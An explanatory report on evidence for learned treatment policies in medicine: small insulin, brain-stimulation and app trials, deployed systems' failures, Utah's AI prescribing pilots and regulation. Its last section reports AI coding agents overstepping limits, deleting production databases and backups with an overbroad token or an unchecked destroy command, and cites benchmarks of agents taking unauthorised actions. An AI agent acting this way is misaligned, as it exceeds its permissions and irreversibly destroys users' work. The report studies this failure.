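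Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). This was a *noninferiority* trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval rules out a loss that large, but it doesn't show that the software was better.

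No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. With 75 patients in the software group, the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as 3.9%. Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the result reflects the software's doses more than the doctors' corrections. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well doctors would catch a dangerous dose.

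Neither trial compared the software with a simple formula. Wang and colleagues made that comparison on past records and found that their system's doses were closer to the doctors' than those of standard dosing rules. One such rule adds 2, 4 or 6 units of long-acting insulin, depending on how high fasting glucose is, and subtracts 2 if it is low. Matching doctors' doses more closely does not mean that patients would do better. If the formula controlled glucose just as well in patients, a hospital would have little reason to use the software, which is harder to check.

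Other randomised trials of AI for managing insulin are also small and short. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven such trials, including the one in Shanghai, from a search up to July 2026. None found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. But the systems ranged from chatbots to automatic pumps, and many did not learn a treatment policy from patient outcomes. In one trial, six adults spent a week using a neural network that closely copied an existing dosing algorithm but used about 1/300 of the memory. It tested whether a device could run the smaller program safely, rather than whether a program could discover better treatment.

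### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to the parts of the brain involved in movement. Standard devices send pulses of a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as slurred speech. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained programs that adjust the strength every two seconds. They tested the programs on four patients at Duke University in supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes.

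The program chose a strength, a, between 0 (off) and 1 (the setting the patient's clinician had chosen), so it could never exceed the usual dose. Its state was the last 20 seconds of *beta activity*, a brain signal that tends to rise when Parkinson's disease is poorly controlled. The reward at each step was

−0.3a if beta activity was below a threshold, and −1 − 0.3a otherwise

If the signal stayed under control, full strength therefore scored −0.3 and half strength scored −0.15. Turning the device off scored −1 if the signal then rose. This scoring favored the weakest stimulation that still worked.

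Gao and colleagues generated their own data for what the title calls offline learning, instead of using data from routine care. They first ran a controller that picked strengths at random, above a lower limit set for the patients' safety and comfort. Between monthly visits, they trained policies on the results, then tested two to four policies at the next visit and added the new data for the next round. Such random exploration would be indefensible in septic shock, but it was acceptable here because a bad setting could cause a few minutes of stiffness or tremor, and staff could restore the usual one.

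This arrangement also avoided confounding by indication at the start, because a random-number generator set the stimulation strength instead of a doctor. The researchers ran a session of standard stimulation between consecutive sessions with learned policies, so they could compare the two within each patient.

The learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy than standard stimulation, and the reduction was statistically significant in all four patients. Most comparisons of beta activity, hand speed, tremor and the patients' own ratings showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as noninferior control of symptoms, but they set no margin like the one in the insulin trial, and a study this small can miss a real loss of benefit. The learned policies ran for a total of about 15 hours across the four patients, too short to detect problems with speech or walking that develop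 over weeks.

The trial also provided a rare check of off-policy evaluation against results in real patients. For each patient, the researchers used past sessions to predict the returns of six learned policies, then compared the predictions with the returns in the clinic. A model that simulated the patient's brain signals and end-of-session results generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. Such a check is possible when a patient can try several policies in one afternoon. It is much less informative about sepsis, where doctors chose the recorded treatments.

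### Exercises after prostate surgery

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking times and the time between toilet visits. For example, it might recommend 15 more minutes of exercise to a man who is following his plan but still leaking. They developed the app with bladder diaries from 150 patients and tested it for three months on 16 other men, aged 61 to 74. All recommendations had to stay within preset limits, and a clinician reviewed uncertain or complicated cases.

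The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four, and the median amount of urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 grams to 3.5. But the study had no control group, and incontinence after this surgery often improves without an app. Eleven of the men had had surgery only one to three months earlier, and the others three to six months. Fan and colleagues therefore present the results as exploratory.

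The app's reward depended on whether patients completed their exercises and kept using the app, with penalties for abrupt changes and for approaching safety limits. The researchers did not train it to reduce leaks because leakage changes slowly and differs greatly between patients, which makes it hard to learn from over short periods. A policy could score well on this reward by assigning exercises that are easy to complete but do little for the bladder.

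The paper is also unclear about how much the app experimented on patients. It says the app learned entirely from past data, without exploration in patients, but also that the app occasionally tried an option other than its highest-rated one. If it did, the preset limits were an important safeguard, because nobody could know in advance how a particular man would respond.

### Randomising small decisions many times

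Phone apps that encourage exercise allow much more experimentation. In a *micro-randomised trial*, a program repeatedly randomises the same person, perhaps several times a day, and measures what happens soon after each decision. Zhao credits the HeartSteps series of studies with helping to establish the method.

In the first HeartSteps trial, which Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019, 37 adults carried a phone app for six weeks. Five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion to be active, with a 60% chance of sending one. The trial therefore had up to 210 random decisions per person and almost 7,800 in total, whereas an ordinary trial of the same people would have had 37. Over the whole study, a suggestion added about 35 steps to the roughly 250 that people took in the next half hour. The effect was much larger at the start and faded as people got used to the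 messages.

A later version of HeartSteps learned during use, raising or lowering the chance of sending a suggestion according to how the person had responded. The designers kept that chance away from zero and one, so the app never stopped exploring. An unhelpful message could annoy someone or make them more likely to ignore the next one, but it was unlikely to cause lasting injury. Ordinary randomised trials can also test such programs. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of an exercise assistant.

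Randomising a high-risk treatment this quickly would be unethical. It would also be less informative, because a micro-randomised trial works best when the effect of one decision shows up before the next. A random dose of fluid at 08:00 may affect a patient's lungs at 20:00, after two more decisions. Even in exercise apps, many studies measure only the immediate response. We cannot conclude from 35 extra steps after a message that anyone's heart is healthier a year later, and Zhao treats lasting health as a separate question.

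### What quick, recoverable outcomes leave untested

All three trials in Frost and colleagues' review chose problems in which researchers could see a result fairly soon and correct most small errors.

| Treatment | When the measured effect appears | Response to a small error | Trial exposure per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Hours | Change the next dose or give sugar | Up to 5 days |
| Brain stimulation | Seconds to minutes | Restore the usual setting | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes |
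| Pelvic-floor exercises | Days to weeks | Shorten the exercises | 3 months |
| Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | Minutes for blood pressure, days or weeks for survival | Change the dose, though organ damage may remain | No trial in the review |

Taking risks in this order is sensible for the same reason that drug trials start with low doses. The trials also showed that a learned program can read live data, produce doses in time and win doctors' acceptance.

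But these trials hardly tested the main reason for using reinforcement learning, which is to choose treatments whose benefit or harm appears much later. The insulin system made seven decisions a day with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one day ahead counted for 48% of its full value and a reward five days ahead for 2.5%. It largely learned to control the next day's glucose. Its success does not show that a sepsis policy can be learned from survival, which requires determining which of 18 decisions contributed to a death.

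The trials were also too small to measure rare, permanent harm. If severe hypoglycaemia affected 1% of patients under ordinary care and a learned policy doubled that rate, a trial would need about 4,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is roughly 30 times as many as the Shanghai trial enrolled.

A trial of the vasopressin rule would need a similar number, but it could still be ethical even though outcomes are irreversible. Doctors already disagree about when to start the drug, so researchers could randomise patients between the rule and usual care without giving anyone a treatment that doctors consider unreasonable. They could exclude patients for whom early vasopressin would be dangerous, let doctors override the advice, and have an independent committee check deaths and injuries from poor blood flow as they occur. Some patients would die in both groups, but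 the trial would compare survival between the groups without relying on doctors' recorded reasons for treatment.

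## Systems in routine use and their recorded failures

Hundreds of thousands of people with type 1 diabetes wear a device that adjusts their insulin every few minutes without a doctor approving each change. Other software has recommended cancer drugs, warned hospital staff of sepsis, and written prescriptions. None of the systems in the table is known to have used reinforcement learning to learn how to treat patients. Their record shows how automation fails in ordinary medical use, but it provides little evidence about policies learned as the AI Clinician's was.

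| System | What it decides or advises | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Insulin dose, automatically | Predicts glucose and applies fixed dosing rules |
| iLet | Insulin dose, automatically | Fixed control method that adapts to each user |
| Watson for Oncology | Cancer treatments, for a doctor to consider | Machine learning from specialists' example cases |
| Epic sepsis model | Warnings that a patient may have sepsis | Regression on past hospital records |
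| Doctronic | Renewals of existing prescriptions | AI agents take a history and apply guidelines |
| Nolla Derm | First prescriptions for acne | Analyses photographs and a questionnaire |

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

Most systems for automated insulin delivery are "hybrid", meaning that the user still has to announce meals.

Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it keeps the user's programmed background rate if the prediction is between 6.25 and 8.9 millimoles per litre. It gives more insulin above that range and less below it, and it stops the background insulin if it predicts a level under 3.9. It can add a correction dose if it predicts a level above 10.0, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the dose calculated from the user's settings. If sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the programmed rate.

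Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which in 2016 became the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system approved in the US, leaves automatic mode after about four hours of delivering insulin at its maximum rate. Glucose readings that stay high for that long suggest that the sensor is wrong or the insulin is not reaching the body.

These limits work because the pump can return to a reasonable treatment, the rate a clinician and the user chose beforehand. They guard better against too much insulin than too little. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so if the tube blocks, the user can develop ketoacidosis within hours, whatever dose the program sets.

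Brown and colleagues reported a six-month randomised trial of Control-IQ in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. The 112 people using it raised their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the 56 using a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at 59%. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. One person in the Control-IQ group had ketoacidosis, after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed.

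The iLet learns more from its user. It starts with only the person's body weight and uses a fixed procedure to adjust its dosing as readings come in. In a 13-week trial of 326 people, published in 2022, it lowered average blood sugar more than usual care did. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia was 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of that size could easily miss a real increase.

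Breton and Kovatchev found in 2021 that 9,451 users of Control-IQ, an automated insulin delivery system, increased the time their glucose was in the target range from 64% to 74% over a year. This is close to the trial result, but the study had no control group and included only people who kept using the system. Karges and colleagues used a registry of young people, mostly in Germany, to compare about 7,000 users of automated systems with a similar number who had glucose sensors and ordinary pumps. They reported in 2025 that severe hypoglycaemia was no more common with automation, and coma from low glucose was rarer. But ketoacidosis was almost twice as common, at 1.74 against 0.96 cases per 100 patient-years.

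Doctors may have given the automated systems to young people who were already struggling, so confounding by indication could explain some of that increase. Other plausible causes are blocked tubing and users paying less attention to a pump that usually works without their help. The Control-IQ trial was too small to settle the question. Its 112 users contributed about 56 patient-years and had one case, which is the number expected at the registry's higher rate.

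### Failures outside the dosing program

Several of the most serious recalls of diabetes devices involved parts that a test of the dosing rule would not examine. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its most serious classification to a recall of Medtronic insulin pumps, including the 670G. The plastic ring that holds the insulin cartridge could break, and the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic had received 26,421 complaints, with 2,175 reported injuries and one death.

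In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app for insulin pumps that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA counted 224 reported injuries. A few months earlier, Insulet had found a different fault in its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones. The app could ignore a decimal point typed at the start of a dose, so ".5" became 5 units.

A sensor fault can make a sound dosing rule harmful. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, and it had received 736 reports of serious injury and seven reports of death possibly connected to the problem. A controller that receives a false low reading will cut the insulin, as designed. Testing on simulated patients would reveal this danger only if the simulator included sensors that fail in the same way.

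### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked treatments for cancer patients, and hospitals in several countries bought it. The main account of its failures comes from the health news outlet STAT, which obtained internal IBM presentations and described them in July 2018. According to the presentations, the program had made "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained IBM's Watson for Oncology largely on *synthetic* cases, which are invented patients for whom a few specialists chose the treatment. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. This training was closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning because it did not use the outcomes of real patients, so it could not show that a treatment the specialists preferred worked badly. A small set of invented patients may also leave out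 combinations of problems that real patients have.

In one example, the program suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. At the time, the drug's label carried a prominent warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. The hospital told STAT that the case was part of a test and that no real patient had received the advice. A hard rule based on the label would have blocked this recommendation, much as a filter could block the doses that Festor and colleagues defined as hazardous in sepsis.

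Published studies of IBM's Watson mostly measured how often its advice agreed with doctors' choices. It matched the cancer specialists' choice for 93% of 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru, but for only about 49% of cases in a Korean study of colon cancer. The difference could be due to the type of cancer, local guidelines or the drugs that insurers pay for. These agreement rates don't measure whether patients would have lived longer on the treatment Watson recommended. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

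### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, included in its software a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The model did not recommend treatment. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

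Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group with most to gain from a warning. These patients accounted for 7% of all sepsis cases.

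Part of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and on what clinicians did, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included orders for antibiotics, so it could "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in a second Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it fell to 0.47 when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to respond. The model depended on information that arrived too late to be useful, as did the sepsis policies that used measurements from after the treatment decision.

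Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT reported that it used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic advised each hospital to train the model on its own patients before using it. Local training may correct for differences between hospitals, but each hospital then runs a slightly different model, to which the Michigan results no longer apply.

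### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies apply for temporary relief from laws that would forbid a product. Its first AI prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, which renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In October, the state added pilots for acne treatment, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

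A Doctronic patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current prescription. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness, then either approves a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how supervision will be reduced. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a similar plan for Nolla Health's service for adults with mild to moderate acne, which began on 5 October.

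| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Doctors review a sample | 5% to 10% a month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Accounts differ on the details. Becker's Hospital Review describes Nolla's final sample as weekly, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients, for a total of 600. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second phase as a 10% sample, a much weaker check than the full review in the contract.

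To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's plan lists measures such as agreement with physicians but sets no pass mark for them.

The two services carry different risks. Nolla's program prescribes only skin treatments, and most of their side effects fade when the patient stops using them. Doctronic's list includes the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Blood thinners can cause a serious bleed, which a review a week later cannot undo. Refusing a renewal can be dangerous too, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

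In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's immediate suspension. They objected that the state had not consulted them and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without assessment may stay on poor treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. But in July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that none of the five people overseeing the program was a doctor.

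### Early results from Doctronic

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of it for later phases.

Results for the first five months cover a small number of patients and come from Doctronic's own physicians. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations.

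The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because it requires only one of two physicians to approve. If every case were equally debatable and each physician approved 91% of the time, at least one would approve in 99% of cases. The actual figure implies that the second physician approved only about two-thirds of the disputed cases, and that neither physician approved in 3% of all cases. That would be 30 of every 1,000 renewals once the system issues them itself. Most of these may be harmless, since the state reports seeing no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

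Physicians also judged each renewal from the history that the program had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the program and the reviewer could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the pilot that include better access to records, independent checks of the company's data and the removal of one drug. The slides also report that reviewers agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for agreement, but it doesn't measure patient outcomes.

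Reviewers considered 31% of the system's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more. If the company does so, the system that treats patients in the next phase will be more permissive than the one whose decisions the physicians checked.

Nolla has had little time to produce results. Its first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so it cannot reach the third before 28 December 2026.

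### What harm the stages could detect

If a fraction p of patients suffer serious harm, the chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the end of each of the first two stages, assuming Nolla's second stage ends at the 500th patient.

| True rate of serious harm | Nolla, 100 patients | Nolla, 500 | Doctronic, 250 | Doctronic, 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
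| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 12% |

These figures are optimistic. They are right only if someone notices every harm in time and connects it with the prescription. They also include patients from the first stage, whose prescriptions doctors had already approved. That review may reveal and stop the most dangerous errors, but the patients' outcomes then depend on the doctors as well as the program. Only 400 of Nolla's first 500 patients receive prescriptions that nobody checked beforehand. If none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. If none of the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second phase does, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 serious harms per 100,000 patients.

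Agreement with physicians is easier to measure because every case provides data, but 100 cases still leave a wide margin of error. If Nolla's program and the physicians agree on 95, the true rate could be from about 89% to 98%. A program whose true rate is 90% would have a 6% chance of agreeing on at least 95 and passing.

Sampling catches even fewer rare errors. If reviewers check a random 10% of prescriptions, an average of ten harmful ones will have gone out by the time a reviewer sees the first. If they check 5%, the average is 20. Nolla's rule that a physician reviews every reported side effect helps more than random sampling if patients notice the harm.

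Harm from Doctronic would also be hard to identify because people who take blood thinners sometimes bleed even when the prescription is right. If 1% of patients would have a serious event under any doctor's care, about ten events would be expected among 1,000 patients. The state would need a comparison group to find out whether the program added to that number, and neither staged plan includes one.

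### Software that changes after approval

Regulators usually approve a fixed version of a medical program, and the manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This requirement is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

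A plan lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. It gives the method for each one, including the data for retraining, the tests, and the results the new version must achieve before release. It also assesses the risks of the changes, alone and combined. For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis warning tool could retrain it every year and release the new version only if it missed no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of patients. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The iLet's adjustment to its user differs from these changes because the FDA reviewed the adjustment procedure as part of the device.

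A prediction tool suits such a plan because the manufacturer can check each prediction against what happened. The manufacturer would have to test a new treatment policy in another trial or through off-policy evaluation, which relies on assumptions about coverage and hidden confounding. An update that recommends different vasopressor doses could therefore meet every criterion in its plan and still be worse for patients.

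US law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals from this system, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case. That leaves the state's contracts to control changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to agree in writing to any amendment to Nolla's safety plan, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm. For the longer term, Utah is considering several approaches, including a form of licence for AI, evidence from clinical trials, and monitoring for changes in performance throughout a program's life.

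The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers medical software and requires an independent body to assess significant changes to most higher-risk devices. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI in devices that need independent assessment. It allows a system to keep learning without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. Providers must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data, as happens when a treatment program learns from records of patients it helped to treat.

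The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly. The Medical Device Regulation governs them in either case.

### What incident reports cannot show

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning of them. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, where a few clear descriptions can be enough to identify a fault such as a broken ring or a missing decimal point.

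Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the incident reports, because the database does not record how many people used the device or for how long, and the share of incidents that reaches it is unknown. Suppose two pumps each have 10,000 users and 20 injury reports. If users report half of the injuries from one pump and a twentieth of those from the other, the true numbers of injuries are 40 and 400. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Reporting rules have since become stricter, but the share reported is still unknown. A report also does not establish that the device caused the injury, because people with diabetes can develop ketoacidosis on any treatment.

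The database was designed for physical devices and is poorly suited to AI. A cracked pump is easier to report than a decline in a model's accuracy caused by changes in a hospital's patients. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety.

Doctronic's contract corrects one of these weaknesses by requiring monthly counts of the renewals the program accepts and refuses, so the state has a denominator. But the company only has to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds after a renewal will probably go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI system renewed the drug.

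A bad treatment decision may not look like an incident. Staff had no reason to report most of the cases that the Epic model missed, because they saw no warning and had no sign that one was missing. If a sepsis policy raised mortality from 30% to 32%, then 320 of every 1,000 patients would die instead of 300. Each death would look like the ordinary result of a severe disease, so no doctor could pick out the 20 extra deaths and report them.

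## What carries over to AI agents outside medicine

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files, send messages or make payments. Like a treatment policy, it takes many actions in sequence, and some of them remove options its user will need later. However, when an agent deletes a company's database, the staff notice much sooner than doctors would notice a slight rise in sepsis deaths.

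### Deleted databases and what came back

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted an online course platform on 26 February 2026. Grigorev, who ran the platform, was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and ran the command that destroys everything listed. This deleted the platform and two and a half years of students' work.

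The agent had announced the command, and Grigorev let it run because it looked logical. The automatic backups were deleted along with the database. Amazon Web Services found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and has a program restore one every night to check that it works.

Two months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database to an agent working on its *staging* (testing) environment. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the firm's cloud host. The token gave access to the whole account, which was more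 than the work required. A deletion made from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one requested by a program took effect at once and made the backups look unavailable too. Railway recovered all the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

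When PocketOS's founder asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The explanation fits the facts, but a language model writes such explanations after it acts, so they may not describe what produced the action.

Copies that the agent could not reach also saved a law professor's work. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, but that Dropbox's version history still had them.

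Other losses may be permanent. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, after which backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count does not show how often agents cause it. The detailed accounts may also make recovery look more common than it is, since people who got their data back may be more willing to write about it.

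### Estimating whether an action can be undone

Researchers worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. One method, which Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced in 2021 and *Learning to Undo* (2025) builds on, looks at the order in which situations occur. For two states s and s′, it calculates

ψ(s′, s) = times s′ comes after s / times the two occur in either order

If a robot's recordings show an open door after a closed one about as often as the reverse, ψ is near 0.5 and opening the door is probably reversible. If a broken glass always comes after an intact one, ψ is 1. Averaging ψ over the states that an action may lead to scores the action without anyone having to label data.

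The score depends on what people or programs did in the recordings. If no one restores a deleted file in the recordings, deletion will score as irreversible even when a backup exists. Hospital records have the same coverage problem.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) has the learner ask a person instead. Once a robot has made an irreversible mistake, every later state in that run is irreversible too, so the person only has to identify the first one. They can find it among 1,000 steps with about ten checks by looking at the middle of the run, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A person can often see that an object has fallen out of a robot's reach, but doctors cannot label dead-ends in sepsis this way because nobody knows at which hour a patient became impossible to save.

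A *side-effect penalty* discourages irreversible changes without forbidding them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed one in 2018, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a paper on classifying agents' actions by reversibility, still cites it. In its simplest form, the learner loses reward in proportion to

(1/|S|) Σₛ max( R₀(s) − R(s), 0 )

where R(s) is 1 if the learner can still reach state s and 0 if it cannot, R₀(s) is the same quantity if it had done nothing, and |S| is the number of states. If deleting a file puts five of ten states out of reach, the penalty is 0.5 times a chosen weight. Comparing with inaction matters, because a learner penalised for every departure from the starting state would have a reason to stop changes that have nothing to do with it. But the formula counts states without asking whether anyone values them. Deleting a scratch file could cost as much as deleting the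 only copy of a contract.

Recent work on agents mostly classifies actions by what it would take to repair their effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back, from the changes the agent has made in the world. Some actions change nothing, some can be undone exactly, and some have no practical remedy. Cancelling a booking falls between the last two if the seat is still for sale at a higher price.

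*POLAR* (2026) plans a sequence of recovery steps before an action runs, so that whoever approves the action can inspect them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory offered any way to roll back, and that even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

### Whether agents stop before they act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail that makes the second one wrong to carry out, such as a missing instruction or conflicting records. A model passes a pair only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks a question in the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

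The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should not. They were no more careful when an action would change something, correctly holding back in 58.5% of such cases, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to report information. When the problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of failures came after the model had received the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped the transfer.

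These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better. Up to then, newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become worse at it but better at completing tasks.

Other tests check for harmful side effects. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four coding products about 7,500 times on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. In one scenario, the folder held two junk files and an old backup that was the only copy of a company's passwords. Three of the four products deleted the backup. Across the tests, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, took unauthorised actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the model. *SNARE* (2026) extended this work to 10,000 runs and found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of tasks.

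Researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke the failure, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead continued real coding sessions. They found that agents overstepped only slightly on average, with a small cluster of more serious cases.

### What developers ask of agents

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, reasoning that this is when waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI asked models in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and to tell users about important side effects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers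 to do the same. The company does not think people need to approve every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), it acknowledges that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants.

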